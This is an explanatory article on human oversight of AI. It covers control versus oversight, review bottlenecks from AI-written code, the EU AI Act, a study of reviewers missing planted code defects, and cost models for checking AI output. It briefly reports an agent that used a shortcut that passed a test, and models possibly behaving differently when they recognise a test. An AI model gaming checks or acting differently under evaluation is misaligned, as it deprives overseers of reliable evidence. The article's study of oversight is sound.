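# Human oversight of AI too capable to supervise directly: its cost, its exemptions and the decline of human competence

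## Human oversight, and why reading the AI's work stops being enough

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means people monitoring the system's work, with the power to correct, override or stop it. Much of the regulation of AI relies on human oversight, including the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The simplest form is direct supervision, in which a person examines what the AI has produced or done and judges it unaided. For example, an editor reads an AI's draft article before it is published, a programmer reads a change an AI proposes to a program, or a doctor looks at the same scan as the software and decides whether the software's finding is right.

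Human review of an AI's work is effective as long as the reviewer has time to look at the work, can act before the damage happens, and knows enough to recognise a mistake. AI systems now make all three conditions harder to meet. This is easiest to see inside the companies that build the systems, where AI writes most of the code and people are still responsible for it.

### Oversight and control

People often use "oversight" and "control" as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two words. They argue that confusing them does practical harm, because a law can require human oversight while leaving engineers and auditors unsure what would satisfy it. They start from research on company boards, where control means "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means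 watching over what others do without doing it oneself.

Applied to AI, control covers the operational measures that prevent failures, such as a limit written into the software or a person who must approve before the system continues. Oversight covers finding failures, repairing their effects and giving people reasons to prevent the next one. It mostly happens after the event, or at the level of management and policy. Human oversight in the broad sense, which includes the power to override and stop a system, involves some of each. Manheim and Homewood, who call the two together "supervision", point out that oversight can prevent a failure only if the overseer has some means of control, such as a way to halt the system.

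The two are not sharply distinct. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. A manager can describe this as a machine plus a separate overseer, or as a single system that includes a person, without changing anything on the factory floor. They hold that the choice still matters because it affects how the firm manages the line. The distinction seems most useful as a reason to ask, when someone claims that a system is under human oversight, whether the person notices errors early enough to prevent the harm.

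### Before, during and after the action

Suppose a small wholesaler uses an AI system to pay its suppliers. The system reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank to pay. A bookkeeper is responsible for the result, and the firm can place her at any of three points.

She can approve each payment before it happens. The system prepares the transfer, and no money moves until she presses a button. This is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop". If she notices an error, the firm loses a few minutes. But the firm can pay its suppliers only as fast as she can read, and her pressing the button is little evidence of oversight by itself, since she can press it without judging the payment.

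Or she can monitor the system with the power to intervene, as a "human on the loop". Payments go out without her approval while she watches a running list, and she can freeze a transfer or shut the system down. Instead of studying every invoice, she looks for unusual ones, such as a bill from a supplier she has never heard of or for ten times the usual sum. An invoice she overlooks now gets paid, whereas before it would have stayed unpaid until she approved it. Aircraft autopilots, medical infusion pumps and industrial robots all work in roughly this way, with fixed limits on the machine and a person watching. Manheim and Homewood note that human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue (the dulling effect of too many warnings) can still lead to failures in all of them.

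The remaining possibility is to review the work afterwards, or "human after the loop". At the end of the month the bookkeeper goes through the bank statement, finds that the system has paid one supplier twice, and asks for the money back. The value of this depends on whether anybody can undo the mistake. Manheim and Homewood say it often works for bank fraud, because banks stop some fraudulent transactions as they happen and catch others in time to reverse them. If the invoice was forged and the forger has emptied the account, the review recovers nothing. The firm can still use what it learns to change its rules and warn other firms, and whoever runs the system has a reason to be more careful. Manheim and Homewood count these as real benefits, but they judge such methods insufficient to prevent people from losing control of an AI system, which is a worry where an accident could kill someone.

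A firm can mix these arrangements, requiring approval for large payments, monitoring the rest and reviewing everything monthly. Before the system runs, the firm can also cap the size of any transfer or hire someone to try to trick the system into paying a false invoice.

### Volume, speed and difficulty

Direct supervision can fail at any of these points, for reasons that call for different remedies.

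The simplest reason that reading stops being enough is volume. If the bookkeeper needs three minutes to check an invoice properly, she can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If the firm grows, or the system takes over invoices from other branches, until 1,280 arrive each day, she has 22.5 seconds for each. The invoices are no harder and she is as competent as before, but she has to skim them, skip most of them, or let them pile up. The firm can solve this problem with money, up to a point, since eight bookkeepers could check all the invoices properly.

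Whether a system acts too fast to supervise depends on the time between its actions and their consequences. If it settles each invoice within a second and the bank cannot recall the money, the bookkeeper watching her list sees each payment too late to stop it, however few there are. Manheim and Homewood's example is the low-level control of a car's fuel injection, which runs far too fast for anyone to supervise as it happens. Engineers set strict limits in advance and have the machinery enforce them, which is possible because they can specify nearly every situation a fuel injector will meet. They cannot do that for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended setting. The firm could also delay every payment by an hour, but it would give up some of what it wanted from automation.

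Some work is also too difficult for the reviewer to check. If one of the invoices comes from a financial firm and the amount due depends on a formula the bookkeeper cannot follow, she could spend the whole afternoon on it and still not know whether the amount is right. A second bookkeeper with the same training would not help. Manheim and Homewood argue that human reviewers in general miss errors either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to find that type of error, and that further review helps only with fallibility.

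Much of the theoretical worry about supervising AI concerns work too difficult for reviewers to understand. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem by seeking ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Yet volume can become the limit before difficulty does. Reviewers cannot keep up if a system produces even ordinary work faster than they can read it, and an operator can make that happen by running more copies. Output grows with computing power, whereas the number of qualified readers grows with hiring and training, and each reader's speed hardly grows at all.

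Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make this case for AI research in particular. They expect volume to threaten human oversight "long before" AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Part of their evidence comes from leading open-source AI projects, where output has risen while human review comments per line of code have fallen. The rate is far lower still for accounts that belong to fleets of automated agents. Comments per line are only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer may read clean code closely and have nothing to say. The fall is consistent with reviewers being stretched, but it doesn't prove that they have stopped reading.

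This is in some tension with Manheim and Homewood's treatment of code, which they offer as a case where understanding has already run out. They write that tests or formal proofs can check a change that an AI makes to a complex system, but that watching the changes as they happen is not meaningful oversight, because even the developers of such systems very often do not understand what a change will do. The two positions may be closer than they look, because understanding takes time. A programmer who could trace the effects of a change in a day cannot do it in ten minutes, so a growing pile of work makes each item harder to understand in practice. But time does not always run out before understanding does. A system that produced one very hard result a month would exceed its reviewers' understanding even though they had plenty of time to study each result.

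The problem of volume also arises in science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) raise for science policy. It also lists keeping peer review working among the needs.

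### AI-written code at the companies that build AI

The best-documented case of work growing faster than people's capacity to review it is the code that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged, meaning accepted into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code merged per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

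Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's strongest model at the time as without any AI, and the company suspects that even this was somewhat high. For oversight, though, the line count is arguably more relevant, because a reviewer has to read even the useless lines, at least for long enough to tell that they are useless.

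In one of the company's examples, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors in April 2026. The engineer overseeing it thought the work would have taken a human four years. A person reading all the fixes as they came in would have had to read close to forty every working day.

Anthropic expects that once AI-written code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they cannot keep pace with what Claude produces, it says, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". The company has already begun to automate review, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website, claude.ai. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so the reviewer would have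 helped, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work, according to a later company update cited by Bodkin and colleagues. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person could do all three without understanding the work.

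Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon gave a more conservative picture. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised the findings in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration", 2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Engineers handed 11.9% of changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. A person checked every change before release.

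The 80% and the 88% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is based on who wrote the code. Google DeepMind's 88% counts the changes in which a person had some hand, so it can include a change that AI wrote almost entirely if an engineer redirected the agent halfway through. Steering is some protection, since it means that a person engaged with the work at least once, but neither figure measures how carefully anyone read the result. The Google DeepMind figure is also changing, and the laboratory's account of itself has shifted since. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting AI's help in building new models for the company's faster progress, while insisting that human oversight would remain essential.

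Figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggest why the amount of AI work people have to read matters while the systems still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%, so the agents still failed more often than they succeeded. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a single month, and use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Spending doesn't directly measure output, and failures are often obvious, such as when a program crashes. Still, OpenAI's researchers are directing fast-growing amounts of work by agents that they cannot yet leave unsupervised.

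Once people can no longer read everything an AI produces, it is unclear how much they should read and whether they will still be able to judge it. Three claims recur in the debate: that as confidence in an AI system grows, the burden of checking its work eventually outweighs the benefit; that some tasks can safely have lighter oversight than others; and that people who rely on AI lose the competence they would need to check it.

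## What separates meaningful oversight from a formality

All three claims concern people who check an AI's work, and a person can hold that job without affecting what the AI does. Oversight is meaningful if it would change the outcome when the AI is wrong, and nominal if the person formally in charge lacks the knowledge, time, attention or power to change it. The two can look identical from the outside, so philosophers, psychologists and lawmakers have tried to specify what else must be true of the overseer, or of the system she oversees, for oversight to be meaningful.

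### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and find that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a philosophical definition and point out that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but could be replaced by a piece of wire because the task involves no judgment.

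The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this theory by treating a weapon or a self-driving car as part of the process by which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If either were different, the system would behave differently. One example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It got new pictures right, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Someone who judged it by its accuracy on those pictures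 would have had no reason to object.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them to account for its effects. This condition isn't met if a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. This can happen even if nobody intends any misuse.

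Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the system acts. People can control a system through what they decided when they built or deployed it, just as a drunk driver answers for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. The account therefore suits systems that run too fast for direct supervision. It is less useful for judging whether a particular mistake will be stopped before it takes effect, because its conditions mainly ensure that someone is answerable for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and whose reasons count, because both depend on the setting. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, so meeting the conditions doesn't necessarily make a bad outcome less likely.

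### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the person instead. They argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The earlier example of the bookkeeper in charge of an AI system that pays her firm's suppliers can illustrate these conditions.

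The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can actually stop or correct a wrong payment. A broken stop button, or an objection that nobody reads, is only a "pseudo-option". She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and how to avert it. Finally, she needs self-control, so that she can decide what to do and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the work. Some jobs are too dull for any normal person to stay attentive, and Sterz and colleagues count oversight in them as ineffective.

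The reviewer also needs fitting intentions, meaning she has to want to prevent the harm. Ordinary office pressures can undermine this. If she has to file a report to justify overriding the system, and she can't easily explain her doubts, she may let the payment go through.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A bookkeeper who notices a forged invoice and could stop it but can't be bothered is to blame for the loss, though her oversight has achieved nothing. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. Without a threshold for epistemic access, one can conclude whenever a reviewer misses an error that she did not know enough about the situation. The condition is therefore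 more useful for classifying failures afterwards than for predicting which reviewers will fail.

Passi and Singh (2026) give a similar list in *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents. Their four components of oversight are knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and intervention in time to matter. Intervention depends on the others because people who can pause a system also need to be able to tell when to pause it.

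In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the test marked it correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer.

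They understood the analysis, but while they had only the output, they couldn't see the agent's work. This is a good reason to treat observation separately from knowledge, though Sterz and colleagues combine the two under epistemic access. Even a complete log may not let a reviewer see the work. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. They find that builders tend to provide ways to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt takes less work to build than a record of the agent's actions that people can follow. They also warn that reliable agents make people complacent, but their list omits the reviewer's will, so a reviewer who no longer cares could still have all four components.

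Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also divide the work among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual scan reports while a developer looks for declining accuracy across many scans and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the system. This fills a gap in the accounts that centre on one reviewer, since someone reading one scan at a time is unlikely to notice a slow decline. But it is hard to count harm that did not happen, especially where errors are rare, so an organisation still needs conditions it can inspect in advance.

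### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act's main provision on oversight, given in its amended form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

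A separate provision, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties do not apply yet. *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

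Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final text of the Act with their own conditions and found that it covers causal power, epistemic access and, less directly, self-control. It has little equivalent to fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do and not why they do it. They also noted that Article 14 requires overseers to understand a system's output but does not mention its input. An overseer without the input is like a bookkeeper who sees a list of payments but not the invoices she most needs to check them.

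A further weakness is that Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do rather than what they actually do. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it, and a reviewer who could override the system but never considers doing so seems to satisfy the provision. The competence requirement may also be easy to meet on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. However, a firm cannot escape the rules altogether by appointing a nominal reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines.

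### A minimum of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep for her oversight of an AI doing that task to remain meaningful. A person above the threshold can verify the AI's output by finding contradictions and unsupported steps, reconstruct the reasoning when something has gone wrong, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. She must meet her role's minimum for each of these abilities, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another.

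Meaningful oversight requires more than vigilance, because an attentive person may notice that something is wrong but be unable to work out what. It does not require full skill at the task. A programmer must be able to reason about what a program has to guarantee and how it could fail, but does not need to remember the language's syntax.

Lin and colleagues speak of a threshold because they expect oversight to fail suddenly. While the AI works normally, it makes up for what the person no longer understands, so her work looks as good as ever. When an anomaly occurs, she needs the understanding she has lost.

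These abilities should be measurable, at least roughly. Lin and colleagues propose periodic tests without AI assistance, similar to the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research. Programmers would diagnose a planted bug, and doctors would review a patient's chart containing planted errors or list the possible diagnoses.

Finding the threshold is harder. Lin and colleagues give no values for the minimums and report no experiment. They answer the objection that their concept is too abstract to use by saying they made it abstract so that each field could fill in the details. That is reasonable for the content of a test, since doctors and programmers have to understand different things, but it does not show that a threshold exists. Researchers could look for one by testing reviewers without AI and counting how many planted errors each of them catches in AI-assisted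 work. If reviewers below a certain test score caught far fewer errors, that score would be the threshold. If the number caught declined gradually with test scores, any pass mark would be a decision about how much risk to accept, as it is in a driving test, though it could still be worth having.

### Three imperfect reviewers

All these accounts agree that meaningful oversight requires someone who understands the system and someone with power over it, and that a person's presence alone is not enough. They differ more on cases where a reviewer has only some of what she needs.

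Suppose the bookkeeper recognises a forged invoice but her freeze button doesn't work. Sterz and colleagues would say she lacks causal power, and Passi and Singh would say she lacks control and the means to intervene. The system also doesn't give her the override that Article 14 requires. She is still well above the threshold of Lin and colleagues, so that threshold can be only one requirement among several. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might even say the payment system is under meaningful human control, if it follows the reasons of the people who designed it and one of them understands it and accepts responsibility. That may be right about the system as a whole, but the firm should not count the bookkeeper as a safeguard. If the firm blames her for the loss, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term Passi and Singh borrow for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure she could not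 prevent.

Taking away a reviewer's power may also affect her knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and less causally connected to a drone crash. The study measured how knowledgeable participants felt, not how much they knew, but people who feel that they know little and can change nothing may well stop trying to learn more.

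If the bookkeeper has a working button but the invoices use the financial formula she cannot follow, she can stop any payment but has no basis for choosing which. If 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong and she stops 100 at random, she should expect to catch one wrong payment and hold up 99 correct ones. To be sure of catching all ten, she would have to stop every payment. Her oversight would be inadequate under all the accounts that centre on the reviewer, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether somebody else in the chain understood the formula.

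An overseer who can intervene in a system can be useful without understanding it well. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and presses the stop button. That person needs to know very little about the robot's software. How much an overseer has to understand depends on how visible the harm is before it happens.

The accounts differ most over a bookkeeper who understands the invoices and can intervene, but approves everything by habit. Lin and colleagues would place her above their threshold, because they say a person can defer heavily to an AI in the moment and still understand enough to recover. She has the components on Passi and Singh's list, and the system she uses may comply fully with Article 14. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain who are motivated to prevent harm, but they could also trace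 her responsibility back to when she stopped checking, as they trace the drunk driver's back to the decision to drink.

Only Sterz and colleagues set conditions that she clearly fails, and even they are unsure which. They suggest that "learned carelessness", which can develop when inattention has had no bad consequences for some time, could be a failure of either self-control or intentions. If nobody could concentrate on the job, the firm has to redesign it, but a person who has chosen not to check needs a reason to start. Better job design may help in the second case too, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people who find the work satisfying are more likely to have the right intentions.

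Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One knew about the habit of accepting unchecked output and called it a matter of discipline. Another said it might happen unnoticed in busy periods.

### An experiment with AI-written code

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested what people do when they have the power to correct an AI's work and the means to investigate it. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and with at least basic knowledge of Python, completed two rounds of three short coding tasks with an AI agent. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. A silent defect violated a requirement or caused an error in an unusual case, but the program still passed the automatic checks. A visible failure made the program fail the checks, and a comment explained the problem.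 Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was hardly higher when they resolved the defect (4.30) than when they missed it (4.12).

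Most of them did check. The counts below show how far they got with the silently flawed programs in each round.

| How far the participant got | Round 1 (36 programs) | Round 2 (35 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
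| Resolved the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants most often missed defects because their checks could not have exposed them. In 23 cases they ran generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. One program that kept a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily have exposed this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five other cases participants produced evidence of a defect but did not realise what it meant.

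Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three things that people call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the experiment measured by their ratings. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading code, running tests and asking questions. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect, and only this counts as meaningful oversight. The distinction matters in practice because an organisation can easily record sign-offs and activity but usually does not know which errors its reviewers missed.

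Some of the indirect measures were related to whether reviewers caught a defect. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But these ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who used keystroke logs to measure diligence could be misled. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

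Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support the view that reviewers need to know the task itself and not just the tool. They also bear on the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, since the three figures look more like a gradual slope than a sudden collapse, but six beginners and seven advanced programmers are too few to distinguish between the two.

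A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore trust, but they call the evidence suggestive because the 1 in 11 comes from six people. Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before any visible failure in the round, so the 50% caught immediately after one is a modest improvement, and most of the contrast depends on the very low figure for those six people. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%, although the contrast survived an adjustment for this.

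The 39% is not an estimate of how many errors professional reviewers catch, because the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and the agent was a controlled one rather than a current commercial system. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. Professionals might do worse in a large codebase they cannot read in full, or better in one they know well and have to maintain. The mismatch between confidence and success seems more likely to carry over to professional work, because it persisted in the second round, after participants had seen the results for their first three programs.

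Participants' success rate rose from 28% to 51% between the rounds. They did extra checking about as often as before, but they chose more relevant things to check and understood the results better. The study had no comparison group that received no feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing their mistakes from the effect of practice. Participants also spent longer on the programs whose silent defects they caught, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code.

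## When checking an AI's work costs more than it saves

Whether a reviewer is worth her wages depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its errors cost, as well as on the share of errors she catches. A reviewer who catches most errors can therefore be a waste of money in one setting, while a less thorough one is worth paying in another. The claim that checking stops being worthwhile as confidence grows rests on a simple calculation, and most objections to the claim are about the numbers used in it.

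### The break-even error rate

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI system to prepare tax returns, and an accountant can check each return before the firm files it. Let p be the error rate, meaning the share of returns that are wrong, and d the detection rate, the share of wrong returns that the accountant catches. L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c is the cost of one check. A check prevents a loss only if the return is wrong and the accountant catches the mistake, which happens with probability p × d. The average check therefore saves p × d × L, and the firm should check when

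p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c / (d × L). If the AI makes errors less often than that, checking costs more than it saves.

Say the accountant catches 60% of wrong returns, an uncaught error costs the firm $2,000 on average in penalties and extra work, and a check takes half an hour and costs $20. The break-even error rate is 20 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 1.7%. If 5% of returns are wrong, the average check saves $60, well above its $20 cost. If 0.5% are wrong, it saves only $6, so the firm loses an average of $14 on every return it checks. The accountant still catches 60% of the wrong returns, but she now spends nearly all her time on correct ones.

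The result depends on the detection rate as well as the AI's accuracy. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 39% of silent defects. At that rate, the break-even error rate would be 2.6%. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare, in which case checking would stop being worthwhile at an even higher error rate.

Only errors that somebody corrects should count towards d. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool had flagged a problem, but no response to a flag removed the error. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contained only failures, it left out any run that a timely correction had saved, so it can't show how often flags lead to repairs in general. Still, the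 results show that a firm could record a fair number of warnings without saving anything.

The same study suggests that checking long tasks can take a lot of work. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was two thirds of the run's length. A reviewer who sees only the end may have to read back through much of the run to find what to fix.

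### When reviewers override correct work

The basic rule assumes that checking a correct return does no harm beyond the accountant's time. But accountants also make mistakes. She might strike out a deduction to which the client was entitled, or "correct" a figure that was right. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and K the cost of each wrong override. Checking now pays when

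p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K

Suppose the accountant wrongly overrides 2% of correct returns, and each wrong override costs $2,000, the same as an error she misses. For 1,000 returns, the sums are as follows.

| | 5% of returns wrong | 0.5% of returns wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong returns | 50 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 |
| Loss avoided | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost of checking | $20,000 | $20,000 |
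| Net result without wrong overrides | $40,000 gain | $14,000 loss |
| Cost of wrong overrides | $38,000 | $39,800 |
| Net result with wrong overrides | $2,000 gain | $53,800 loss |

An override rate of only 2% nearly eliminates the gain from review when the AI's error rate is 5%, and it raises the break-even error rate from 1.7% to 4.8%. Below an error rate of about 3.2%, the firm would lose money on these reviews even if the accountant worked for free. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct returns to spoil.

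This matters most once the AI is more accurate than its reviewer. Suppose the reviewer works out a yes-or-no question for herself, and her answer prevails whenever she and the AI disagree. The final error rate is then her own. If she is wrong 3% of the time and the AI 1%, her review triples the errors. A less accurate reviewer can still help if she intervenes only where she has good grounds, or if her objection sends the case to a colleague instead of changing the answer. A second look at a correct return might cost $50, compared with $2,000 for a wrong override. At the 0.5% error rate, that would reduce the cost of wrong overrides from $39,800 to about $1,000. Checking would still lose money at that rate, but only because of the accountant's time.

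### A rare but very expensive error

The calculation so far supports checking less as the AI improves. But it uses one average loss for all errors, and a low error rate doesn't mean the remaining errors are small.

Suppose one return in 10,000 contains an error that would cost the firm $1 million, perhaps because the AI mishandled the sale of a client's company. If the accountant catches 60% of these errors too, each check is worth an extra 0.0001 × 0.6 × $1,000,000, or $60. At an ordinary error rate of 0.5%, this raises the value of a check from $6 to $66, and the firm should go back to checking every return. Even with the expensive overrides in the table, checking every return is still worthwhile, but only by about $6 per return.

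The firm may also have reason to worry about the rare error more than its average cost suggests. In the calculation, a single loss of $1 million counts the same as 500 losses of $2,000 spread over several years. But the single loss could bankrupt a small firm that could pay for the smaller ones out of its income.

There are two objections to this conclusion. The accountant may be worse at catching the rare error, since she has probably never seen one. Ignoring wrong overrides, checking every return would cover its cost if she caught only 14% of the million-dollar errors, but she might not catch even that many if she doesn't understand them. The firm could also check only the returns where a loss that large is possible, if it can identify them.

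The result depends on a probability that the firm can hardly know. If the expensive error occurs once in 10,000 returns, the firm should check everything, but if it occurs less than about once in 43,000, it should not. The firm could not tell which is true from 10,000 returns without such an error, because even at a rate of one in 10,000 there would be a 37% chance of seeing none.

### How many clean cases would be enough

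If failures occur independently in one of every 10,000 cases on average, the chance that n cases contain no failures is 0.9999 to the power n. That chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 cases. So if the firm examines 30,000 returns and finds no such failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure is rarer than one in 10,000. With one failure, it would need about 47,000 returns to make the same claim.

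This assumes that the accountants would recognise every failure. If they catch only 60%, a true rate of one in 10,000 would show up in their checks as 0.6 in 10,000, and they would need to check about 50,000 returns without finding a failure. At $20 a check, that is $1 million, the same as the loss the firm is worried about. The checks would also catch ordinary errors, so the money isn't all spent on reassurance. Still, a firm that has run an AI for a few months without trouble has usually seen far too little of its work to be confident about failures this rare.

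The 60% is itself an estimate. The firm can measure it by planting known mistakes, but the detection rate for planted mistakes may not apply to a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

A clean record also counts for little if the next cases are different. Parliament may change the tax law, the firm may take on clients with foreign income, or the AI's supplier may replace the model. The firm then has to judge, without a formula, how much of the old evidence still applies. Developers face a version of this problem with safety tests. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August,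 lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

An AI's errors are also unlikely to be independent. Twenty copies of one model are likely to share a misunderstanding, whereas twenty human accountants would probably misunderstand different things. If the AI misreads a new rule about home offices, it will do so for every client who works from home, and the firm will get hundreds of errors in the same week. For the same reason, 30,000 clean returns may provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests would. If the clients fall into 300 types, with nearly identical clients within each type, and the AI gets each type either always right or always wrong, the firm has in effect tested 300 cases.

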